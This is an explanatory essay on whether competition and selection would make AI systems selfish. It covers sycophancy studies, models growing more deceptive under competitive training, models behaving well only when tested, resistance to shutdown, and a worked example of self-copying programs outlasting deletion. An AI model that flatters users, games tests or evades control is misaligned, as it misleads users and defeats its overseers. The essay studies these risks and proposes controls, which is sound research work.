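People who think competition favours intelligence can point to how often it has evolved. Octopuses, crows and elephants became intelligent separately (section 4), which biologists call convergent evolution. This suggests that many different environments reward intelligence. It doesn't show that most do, since the great majority of lineages never became particularly clever.

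Grisogono (2020), in *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?*, describes a mechanism that could increase intelligence. When one species becomes more intelligent, it makes life more complicated for its prey, its rivals and other members of its own species, which favours greater intelligence in them too. This process continues only if further improvements can evolve and their benefit is large enough. Grisogono says that either condition can fail, and that intelligence usually reaches a plateau. A species can also escape the contest by finding a niche where life is simpler.

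Human dominance is the best evidence for the value of intelligence. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that people and their livestock make up about 96% of the world's mammals by weight. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that gorillas and tigers are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on us.

This dominance came late, however. Human brains reached roughly their present size long before anyone farmed or wrote, and for most of the time since then people were few. Gould notes in Discover that reading and writing appeared tens of thousands of years after large brains, so he regards them as by-products of brains that grew for other reasons. If so, intelligence brought humans great power only after they had accumulated a lot of shared knowledge, and large brains did not evolve because of that power.

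Gould's argument and the argument from human dominance use different measures of success. Bacteria have left far more descendants than humans, but people decide whether to build a dam or save the gorillas. Succession concerns control of the future, so machines would not have to outnumber humans or bacteria. Gould's argument refutes the idea that evolution was always heading for intelligence, and with it the idea that machines are the next step. It does not refute premise 4, because companies and governments already reward intelligence, even if most natural environments do not.

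### What machines do better

Hendrycks compares people with future AI systems on several counts and concludes that the machines will be fitter on every one, often vastly. He starts with speed, noting that microprocessors switch a million to a billion times faster than neurons. If an AI thought a million times faster than a person, each second would give it the equivalent of 11 days to plan its next sentence.

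The arithmetic is right, but thinking speed depends on more than switching speed. A language model has to do billions of small calculations to produce one word, and section 3 described evidence that a single neuron does as much computation as a small network. Current models write perhaps dozens of words a second, whereas a person speaks two or three, so the advantage is large but far less than a factor of a million. It also doesn't help much when the work involves waiting, as in a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

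Copying is a stronger advantage. People need nine months to make a child and about 20 years to raise one, and the child inherits only half of each parent's genes. A computer can copy a trained AI exactly in the time it takes to move the files. A surgeon's skill is lost when she dies, but a company with one good AI accountant can run a thousand copies of it if it can pay for the hardware. But the copies share the original's mistakes, so one flaw or one successful attack could affect all of them at once. Hendrycks expects AI populations to vary partly for this reason, and compares this to farmers planting several kinds of seed.

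Machines also have an advantage in learning. Hendrycks expects AI systems to read everything written on a subject within hours and to coordinate in groups of millions, whereas a person can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships. Developers can also save what one system learns and load it into others. Farmer and Belin thought this inheritance of acquired traits would make artificial life evolve quickly. People also pass on what they learn, through teaching and writing, but each child has to start from the beginning.

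Evidence on ability increasingly supports Hendrycks. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure. These are mostly software tasks with clear criteria for success, so the results do not show that a machine could do two days of a nurse's work.

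Hendrycks also treats automation as a sign that natural selection favours AI over humans. This confuses economic fitness with reproductive fitness, since a clerk who loses her job to a program does not have fewer children as a result. The selection rule also applies only to variants within one population, and people and programs do not form one. Hendrycks describes something closer to competition between species, where the outcome depends on what each species needs.

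### What counts as a generation?

Hendrycks argues that evolution depends on the number of generations, not years. He thinks several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Under the selection rule, a variant with a 3% advantage takes 156 generations to grow from 1% of a population to a majority. How much time that takes depends on what counts as a generation.

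| A generation is | Length | 156 generations take |
|---|---|---|
| a human parent's age at a child's birth | 25 years | 3,900 years |
| the release of a new AI model | two months | 26 years |
| an automatic change to a program, with a test | one hour | six and a half days |

The gap between 26 years and a week comes entirely from the choice between the last two rows. An hourly generation makes sense for small changes that a computer can test within the hour, such as a code repair. Nobody can find out in an hour whether an AI manager keeps a company solvent, so selection for that ability must be much slower. Making unchanged copies doesn't speed it up, because selection needs new variants.

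The speed of a takeover also depends on the size of the advantage. If users copy one model at twice the rate of its rivals in every generation, its share of all copies grows from 1% to more than half in seven generations, which takes 14 months if each generation lasts two months. Human choices could therefore let one model take over quickly even if generations are not very short.

Meanwhile, human genes will hardly change. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, considers whether people who leave their thinking to AI might evolve smaller brains, which would save energy and make childbirth safer, but says this could take thousands of generations. However, people respond to new competitors mainly by passing laws, inventing tools and learning new skills, often within a few years, rather than through genetic change, so 3,900 years is the wrong figure to compare with the machines' 26.

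Reproducing quickly also doesn't give organisms control over other species. Bacteria that divide every half-hour go through more than 400,000 generations for each human one. This helps them evolve resistance to drugs, but it hasn't given them control over what people do with the planet.

### What machines still need

An AI system needs chips and electricity to run, and people supply both. Most of the world's advanced chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Those companies depend on miners, chemists, truck drivers and courts that enforce contracts. A human body repairs itself and runs on food, and its brain uses about 20 watts, while a single data-centre AI chip can draw 700 watts.

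Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows this dependence. Microsoft tried to protect Internet Explorer by building it into Windows, but users found that websites worked badly in it and switched to Chrome. Chrome's speed helped it spread only because users wanted a fast browser and chose to install it. The spread of today's AI models depends on what people want and choose in much the same way.

Sherwin argues that people have the chance to limit any harm from AI because it comes only from organisations that humans run, though he adds that this may not last. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems could eventually do without people, and he may be right, but they would need to take over many physical jobs first. Machines that depend on people can still be very dangerous to some of them, but, like parasites without hosts, they would not survive the loss of everyone they depend on.

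### Do people and machines use the same resources?

Premise 3 is that humans and machines compete for the same things. Ecologists have long studied when one competitor eliminates another. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, in tubes with the same limited food supply, and one drove out the other. When he paired the loser with a third species that fed on yeast at the bottom of the tube, both survived. The general principle, called competitive exclusion, is that two species can't coexist indefinitely if the same resources limit them in the same way. A species' niche is the resources and conditions it needs to live.

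The standard equation for this kind of competition shows what would matter for people and machines:

growth in the number of people = rN × (K − N − αM)/K

N is the number of people, M is the number of machines, and r is how fast the human population grows when it has plenty of room. K is how many people the Earth could support without machines, and α is how many people's worth of resources each machine takes.

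Suppose that K, the number of people the available resources can support, is 10 billion, and that there are 100 billion machines. If each machine uses 0.05 of the resources a person needs, together they use enough for 5 billion people, which leaves room for another 5 billion. If each uses 0.2, they would need enough for 20 billion, which leaves no room for people. How fast the machines reproduce affects how soon they reach 100 billion, but not whether people can live alongside that many. Their advantages in copying are therefore less decisive than Hendrycks suggests, and the amount of land and energy each machine uses matters more.

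At present, α may well be negative, which would mean that humans and machines increase each other's numbers and that an equation for competitors does not fit them. Tractors and fertiliser factories increase the number of people the Earth can feed, and people build more of them as a result.

Sherwin expects little competition even if AI becomes independent, because humans and machines suit such different environments. People need water and oxygen, which damage machines, and machines can tolerate cold, heat and radiation that would kill people. On this view, the Moon and Mars are better places for machines than most of the Earth, and an intelligent AI would see the benefit of moving there.

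This seems too optimistic. The Moon has no power stations or chip factories, so machines would have to use the Earth's resources first, perhaps for a long time. Data centres also need many of the same resources as people. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. They often share grids with homes, and some use fresh water for cooling. Even machines that preferred Mars would have no particular reason to leave the Earth alone, just as people who like the coast still build mines in the mountains.

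### Comparative advantage

In an economy, the weaker party can gain from competition with a stronger one. Economists explain this by comparative advantage: trade depends on who gives up least to do a job, not on who does it best. Suppose that in one hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or teach 10 lessons, and a person can draft one contract or teach two lessons. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 contracts for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only half a contract. If the person teaches two lessons, the machine has 12 minutes to spare and can draft 20 more contracts. Someone who wants both contracts and lessons will therefore do better by employing both the machine and the person.

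This guarantees the person some work but not a living. An hour of her teaching saves 12 minutes of the machine's time, so if pupils don't mind who teaches them, nobody will pay her more than those 12 minutes cost. Her wage can't exceed

machine time that her hour replaces × price of machine time

If machine time costs $50 an hour, she can earn at most $10 an hour. If factories make so many machines that the price falls to $5, she can earn at most $1 an hour, or $8 in an eight-hour day. She can't live on that if food and rent cost $20 a day. But if there is so much other work for machines that their time costs $500 an hour, she could earn up to $100 an hour.

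She needs the price of machine time to stay high compared with the price of food and housing. Cheap machines could lower both prices. They could make food much cheaper to produce, but they could also use land and energy that would otherwise feed and house her.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Economists disagree about what to expect. Noah Smith is optimistic in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that computing power will always be limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another. If AI becomes extremely valuable, the jobs it isn't used for will also be valuable, and people can be well paid to do them. He admits that AI might make energy and other necessities too expensive, and thinks governments may have to prevent this.

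Matthew Barnett takes the pessimistic side in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially any work a person can. Barnett accepts comparative advantage but points out that it doesn't guarantee that wages stay above any particular level. AI could multiply the effective number of workers much faster than the supply of land and other scarce resources could grow, so each extra worker would add less to output.

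In a simple model, output equals A × land^0.1 × labour^0.9, where A is technology and labour includes both people and machines that can replace them. Wages are then proportional to A × (land/labour)^0.1. If AI multiplies labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by half, and doubling A would restore them. If land matters more, with an exponent of 0.3, wages fall to about an eighth of their original level, and A would have to grow eightfold to restore them. The optimists and pessimists disagree partly about how much scarce resources matter and partly about whether technology will keep pace.

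In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but collapse if machines can eventually do every task. Wages may fall even before machines can do everything if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many people competing for the remaining jobs.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, wages end up equal to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Workers could still earn good wages from a tiny share of an enormous economy, so his result doesn't imply that people starve.

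People can also live without wages if they own shares or land, or if the state supports them, as it does many pensioners. In the 1980s, Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars took over their work. But horses, unlike people, couldn't own property or vote. Low wages would be much more dangerous to people who had also lost their property and political power.

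So far, there is little sign of a collapse. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on profits remained at 37%.

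A large gain in ability can produce a much smaller gain in finished work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Releasing software also takes testing, decisions and agreement between people, and these may now be slowing releases.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not caused widespread displacement in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This fits the idea that AI replaces the routine work employers used to give to beginners. Other changes in hiring could also explain part of the gap, and we can't tell from this figure whether those young people found work elsewhere or at what wage.

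## Would selection make AI systems selfish?

Machines that take people's jobs while doing what their owners want are less to be feared than machines that protect and spread themselves at human expense, as many animals do at the expense of their rivals. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun doesn't expect AI systems to become selfish in this way. In a passage that Boudry quotes, LeCun argues that they never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. He writes that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", which leaves people free to choose what the intelligence is for.

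LeCun is right that intelligence alone doesn't make anything try to survive. Deep Blue was skilled at chess but did nothing to stop its engineers from switching it off. But the text that language models learn from is full of characters who lie, bargain and fight for their lives, so a model could learn to act similarly without having evolved to do so.

Another argument for the same worry, instrumental convergence, doesn't involve evolution either. Whatever goal an agent has, it will usually do better if it keeps running and acquires resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument aside. Even if they are right about selection, AI systems might still resist control for this reason.

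Hendrycks thinks that AI systems will go through natural selection. He claims that selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A male lion often kills cubs that other males have fathered, because their mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A lion that cared for every cub would father fewer of his own, so a gene for such kindness would die out. Under this very broad definition, Hendrycks also counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without work, as the tractors in section 1 did. To show that AI systems would be dangerous in a way that tractors are not, he needs to show that selection would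 favour traits such as lying to people or resisting their control.

### Why weaker rules might win

Hendrycks finds all three of Lewontin's conditions in AI development. AI systems vary because many developers build them, and armies, companies and private users adapt them to different tasks. Heredity exists because developers base new systems on the code, data and designs of earlier ones. A new system only has to resemble an old one, not copy it exactly. Fitness differs because people use, copy and imitate some systems more than others.

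Hendrycks then argues that selection would generally favor AI agents with weaker constraints, because having more options helps them outperform the others. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its own AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when nobody is looking.

Whether lying pays depends on how often someone finds out. Suppose an honest sales agent closes 100 deals a year and earns $1,000 on each, and that in five of them a lie would bring in another $2,000. A dishonest agent would make $110,000 and the honest one $100,000. But if customers discover one lie in ten and each discovery costs the company $30,000, the five lies cost $15,000 on average and bring in only $10,000. An agent that judged the risk correctly would tell none of them. Being unable to lie can even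 be an advantage, because customers will pay more to deal with a seller they know can't deceive them.

Hendrycks expects companies to relax their checks over time. A company might inspect its AI's advertisements for a year, find nothing wrong and stop looking. Later it might let the AI plan whole campaigns, spend money and hire people, because waiting for human approval would make it slower than its rivals. Systems would also last longer if they were hard to switch off, for example because a business couldn't run without them.

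He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could read. Later programs taught themselves to play, and today's language models have abilities that their developers didn't plan or predict. This history shows that developers have given up transparency for better performance, but not that the less transparent systems are more selfish.

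### Why animals help one another

Natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats give blood to hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives feeding a queen's young. Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations for such cooperation and argues that none of the mechanisms would protect people from AI.

The first is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives may carry it too. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that this happens when

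r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring, and r measures how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half. If a helper gives up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more, then 0.5 × 3 is greater than 1, and the gene spreads. Between a person and an AI, r is practically zero, so no benefit to the person would be large enough. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. He adds that copies of similar AI systems would be close kin to each other, so kin selection might lead them to cooperate against us.

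Another explanation is reciprocity: animals help those who are likely to help them in return or who have a reputation for helping. This works only while both sides have something to offer. People trade favours with their neighbours but rarely with ravens, and Hendrycks expects advanced AI systems to have as little to gain from us as we have from ravens. Comparative advantage (section 5) gives such systems some reason to trade with us, but they may offer very little in return.

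Selection may also act on whole groups, because a group whose members cooperate can defeat a group of cheats. This would favour AI systems that cooperate with people only if mixed groups did better than groups of AI systems alone, which they won't if the people add nothing. Groups that cooperate internally can also be brutal to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops.

Lastly, AI systems might reason their way to morality, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, following those truths is good for humans, and the AI systems act on them. An AI that tried to maximise happiness might replace people with digital minds that were happier and used less energy.

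These explanations matter when nobody chooses which individuals breed. Sheepdogs help shepherds because shepherds bred from the dogs that helped, not because sheepdogs are our kin in Hamilton's sense or worked out moral truths.

### Dogs and their breeders

Boudry and Friederich base their reply on domestication, which they define as human control of reproduction. Dogs vary, inherit their parents' traits and differ in how many puppies they have, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Yet people have made most breeds friendly and obedient by killing dogs that bite or not breeding from them. Lewontin's conditions are therefore not enough to produce selfishness.

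Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad sense to show that AI systems are subject to it, and a narrower sense, selection without a breeder, to show that it produces selfishness. They point out that GPT-5 didn't arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild, because people decided to develop and release GPT-4 and its successors.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix, where he argues that the breeders are not really free, because companies choose the AI that keeps them competitive, which may not be the one they would otherwise prefer. If someone breeds an unselfish but weaker AI, someone else can release a more selfish one that beats it. He therefore treats nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection and sees little use in the distinction.

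Hendrycks is right that competition limits what breeders can choose, but this doesn't make their selection blind. Dairy farmers also face fierce competition, and it has produced cows that give a lot of milk, because buyers pay for it. It hasn't turned the cows back into wild cattle. So the outcome depends on what buyers, owners and regulators reward, and Hendrycks has to show that they would reward selfishness.

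Domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry adds in his own essay that even friendly dogs sometimes bite, because breeders never completely removed the wolf's traits. AI systems have no wolf ancestry, but those trained on human text may have picked up comparable habits.

### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich also argue that the evolution of AI is only partly Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", in which one places a population along several scales instead of asking only whether natural selection applies to it. The scales include how accurately individuals copy themselves and whether they have specialised reproductive parts, as animals have eggs and sperm. Others are whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness and how far success depends on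 an individual's own features rather than luck.

A population of animals scores high on most of these scales. Human empires are a marginal case because they compete and grow but don't produce distinct offspring. AI models differ from typical organisms in several ways:

| | Bacteria in a patient | AI models on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | mostly random copying errors | mostly engineers' decisions |
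| Size of the changes | mostly small | sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of inherited features | mostly the parent cell, sometimes a neighbour | earlier models and rivals' models |
| What determines which variants spread | the drug and the body's defences | developers, customers and regulators |

The third row concerns what biologists call horizontal transmission. AI companies borrow one another's ideas, especially when a developer publishes its model, so AI lineages mix. Boudry and Friederich say that this weakens natural selection. That may be true for whole models, but it offers little protection against the spread of a particular trait. Drug resistance spreads partly because bacteria pass the genes for it to their neighbours, including other species. Companies could likewise copy from one another a technique that makes users return to a chatbot more often.

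Foresight is more important to Boudry and Friederich's argument. Engineers understand some of what a change will do, so they don't have to wait for a lucky accident. They can also choose which variants to keep, which Boudry and Friederich consider the more consequential power. Even if every variant arose at random, a breeder could keep selfishness from spreading by consistently rejecting the selfish ones.

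### One equation for both sides

Neither side says how strong these pressures are. The economist Tyler Cowen made this complaint about Hendrycks in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the chance of doom above 80%, had not built a mathematical model of competition, since biology and economics have many. He wanted the model to assume that people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and that people can use contracts to control AI systems, as they do with employees.

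The second assumption comes from the economics of hiring someone whose effort the employer can't observe. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the employer can charge a fixed fee and let the worker keep whatever the business earns beyond it, which gives the worker a strong incentive to do the job well. This arrangement could work with an AI that valued the earnings and couldn't take them by other means. It would be less effective if the AI could falsify the accounts.

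The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that shows where the two sides disagree. Hendrycks cites it but doesn't write it out. Let z be some trait, such as how often a model deceives its users, and let w be the model's fitness. Then

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / (mean w) + E(w × Δz) / (mean w)

The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if models with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term is the effect of changes during transmission. Δz is the difference in the trait between a model and its successors, and E is the average over all the models.

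In an invented example, two models are equally common. One deceives users 20% of the time and has a fitness of 1.2, and the other deceives them 10% of the time and has a fitness of 0.8. Mean fitness is 1, and the mean deception rate is 0.15. After one generation, the more deceptive model makes up 60% of the population, and selection has raised the mean deception rate by 0.01, to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

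Now suppose the developers retrain both models before releasing the next generation and cut each deception rate by 0.05. The second term is then −0.05, and the mean falls to 0.15 + 0.01 − 0.05 = 0.11. A cut of 0.01 would have been enough to cancel the effect of selection.

The mean would approach but not exceed 0.2, the rate of the more deceptive model, if the developers did nothing, the fitness values stayed the same, and no new variants appeared.

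Hendrycks expects competition to make the first term positive and to defeat attempts to correct it through the second. Boudry and Friederich think people can influence both terms. If customers disliked deception enough to reverse the two fitness values, selection alone would lower the mean to 0.14. The equation is true by definition, so researchers can decide between these views only by studying users and developers to find the actual values of w and Δz.

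### What users reward

Cowen's first assumption seems reassuring because most people would not want a ruthless assistant, but they may like one that flatters them. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users and praise them sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models for it. When asked for general advice, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than human advisers did. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

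The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version and others to a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Nevertheless, they rated the answers as 9% better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

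If more visits lead a company to keep a model and build its successor from it, sycophancy increases fitness, even though it leaves users with worse judgement. But the experiment measured what people said they would do, not which product they later paid for. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites other researchers who found a more direct harm. When users disagreed with answers to medical and mathematical questions, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases.

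Flattery doesn't always make people trust a model more. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, a less friendly model gained trust by agreeing with them. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), agreement lowered trust when the model was already very friendly, because people found it inauthentic or manipulative. Selection by users might therefore favour flattery that they don't notice.

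Retraining can make sycophancy worse too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which weakened the part of that signal that had kept sycophancy in check. *Position* (2026) treats such withdrawals as evidence that flattery is a predictable result of training for short-term approval. In the invented example, if training on users' ratings raised each deception rate by 0.02, the mean would rise from 0.15 to 0.18, and selection would account for only a third of the increase.

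This episode supports both sides. The pressure came from what users liked, as Hendrycks would predict, but OpenAI noticed the result and reversed it, as a breeder would. Companies can't always do this easily. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days.

### Training a model to sell

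El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested more directly whether competition makes models deceptive. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and instructed them to be truthful. Another AI played an audience of 20 people and chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then trained the models on the winning versions using two methods, one of which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

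Across two models and five kinds of misbehaviour, misbehaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations. With the second training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

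The results do not show that deception caused the models to win. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its win rate against the untrained model was only 0.08 percentage points above an even split. Llama's social media posts became more popular while its rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6%, or to 5.5% with the second method. Competitive training may therefore increase deception as a side effect, and sometimes reduce it. Most of the rates were also low, and the audience was simulated except in the sales test with real people. El and Zou still give reason to doubt that a model told to be honest will stay honest when its training rewards something else.

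### When developers can't measure the trait

Breeders can select only against what they can detect. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Regulators were therefore rewarding cars for passing the test, whether or not they were clean on the road. Similarly, an AI that could recognise a test might behave well until the test was over.

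Retraining the two invented models might mainly teach them to behave well when someone is testing them. If each deception rate fell by 0.05 in tests but by only 0.005 in normal use, the developers would see the mean fall from 0.15 to 0.11 and have no reason to intervene. But the real mean would rise to 0.15 + 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.155.

There is some evidence that this could happen. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking instructions. In their tests, the training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model did this from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that someone was testing it, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

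Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument may be circular. An AI that hides its selfishness to survive a test must already be selfish, so the test can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also say that a truly Darwinian account would need deception to increase gradually over many generations without developers noticing and responding, and they know of no good reason to expect this.

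The first objection applies to an AI that schemes to protect itself, but deception doesn't have to begin that way. Training on approval can make a model with no aim of its own say what people want to hear. If developers then keep the models that score best, they will also keep those whose faults the tests happen to miss. The second objection is harder to answer because the evidence so far covers only single rounds of training and a few product releases, which is too little to show a steady increase.

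### Aeroplanes and reactors

Competition can make products safer. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete hard and that flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, and an airline that neglects it can go out of business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the company's security, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Regulators also forced the whole industry to improve.

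Nuclear power followed a similar path. Early critics expected competition between operators to erode safety standards, but nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of electricity, even counting major accidents. Pressure came from regulators as well as customers, and Boudry gives much of the credit to the public fear of radiation that led to strict regulation.

Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both industries. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers understand, whereas people can use a general AI for almost anything, so regulators can't list every danger in advance. Engineers also know much less about how an AI works inside. Boudry and Friederich answer that farmers domesticated plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genes. Some of the results were bad, such as poisonous potatoes, but farmers still guided the selection.

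A more important difference is how quickly people discover the harm. When two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators grounded the model worldwide. Boeing had rushed its development to compete with Airbus, so competition did reduce safety, but the visible crashes forced a correction. A person whose chatbot encourages them to wrongly blame a friend may never discover the mistake and may recommend the chatbot to others. The comparison with aviation is therefore most convincing for AI failures that victims can see and trace to a particular product.

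### If people lose control of copying

Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's argument. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they could well become selfish and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral. They can't rule out that someone will set up such a contest on purpose or that AI systems will escape through human error.

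But they don't think independence would necessarily lead to blind selection, because a very intelligent AI could plan its own development and would have little reason to leave it to chance. Hendrycks describes how selection might continue anyway. If several AI systems could rewrite their own values, those that cared most about spreading would tend to displace those that also cared about other things, a process he calls fitness convergence. Planning by each system would not prevent this, because selection would still act among the planners. Preventing it would take an agreement or authority that covered all of them, or one system without serious rivals.

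Boudry and Friederich began further apart than their joint paper suggests. Boudry was much less worried about AI, but he writes that he now takes evolutionary dangers more seriously. Friederich has become less worried about selection but remains concerned about other risks. Hendrycks doesn't think selfish AI is inevitable. He proposes better training objectives, built-in constraints on behaviour, regulation, and groups of AI systems that restrain dangerous ones. All of these would change which systems survive and spread, so they depend on people keeping some of the control a breeder has over selection. Participants in the 2026 exchange in PNAS also disagreed about how close AI systems are to escaping that control.

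## How close are AI systems to evolving without human control?

On 20 April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Such systems may soon emerge from current work on generative AI, agents and robots, according to their abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*.

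They don't think an AI would need human-level intelligence to be dangerous in this way. The rabies virus has five genes and no brain, yet it can make a dog more likely to bite, which passes the virus on.

### Breeders and ecosystems

AlphaEvolve (section 4) and AutoML-Zero are examples of the breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control copying. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations until they rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves, and the variants that persist and spread become common without anyone choosing them, as in Tierra.

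One scenario could turn into the other in small steps. Suppose a company lets its sales agents start copies of themselves when orders are high, and later lets them rent the computers to run them on. It keeps every agent that earns more than it costs. The company still sets a criterion for which agents survive, but if nobody checks how the agents make money, those that cheat customers will spread as easily as honest ones.

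Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also think that breeding AI is riskier than breeding cattle. Breeding cows for higher milk yield doesn't make them better at escaping, so farmers keep control of the herd. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which a system could also use to deceive people or evade their control. In a passage Boudry quotes, they describe this kind of selection as "closing the very gap that enables human control".

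### Why weak control favours escape

AI systems would come to resist control much as bacteria come to resist antibiotics, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control.

Suppose a million programs are loose on the internet, and each runs for one day, makes three copies of itself and then stops. Defenders delete 90% of the copies, so each program leaves 0.3 successors on average, and the whole population would be gone in about two weeks. But one program has a mutation that makes it harder to find, and defenders delete only half of its copies, so it leaves 1.5 successors on average. If chance doesn't eliminate its line early, after nine days there will be about 38 programs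 of its kind and only 20 ordinary ones. After 30 days there will be nearly 200,000 programs, almost all descended from the mutant.

The press release concludes that control must be central, "absolute and complete". The example doesn't show that control must be that strict. If the defenders deleted 70% of the mutant's copies, it would leave 0.9 successors on average and die out too. Control has to keep every variant from leaving more than one successor on average. Doctors eradicated smallpox this way, without vaccinating everyone. This is difficult because defenders have to allow for variants that don't exist yet.

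AI could also produce such variants faster than bacteria do. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks explains in *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026) that, according to the three authors, a language model could predict which ability it needs to survive and then find code that provides it.

### Controls on copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose a control for each part of the evolutionary process:

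- Copying: a person must approve before an AI system deploys or hosts itself.
- Heredity: developers must record and review the origin of adapters, which are small files that modify a model, and of merges, which combine the weights of several models.
- Selection: developers must test routinely for deception, so that deceptive variants lose out.

Other proposed precautions include licences, audits and staged releases. *Robot Evolution* (2021) suggested similar precautions for robots that reproduce, including a kill switch and central sites for building them. Robots would be easier to control this way than AI models, because someone has to supply the parts and a workshop, whereas anyone with enough storage can copy a published model.

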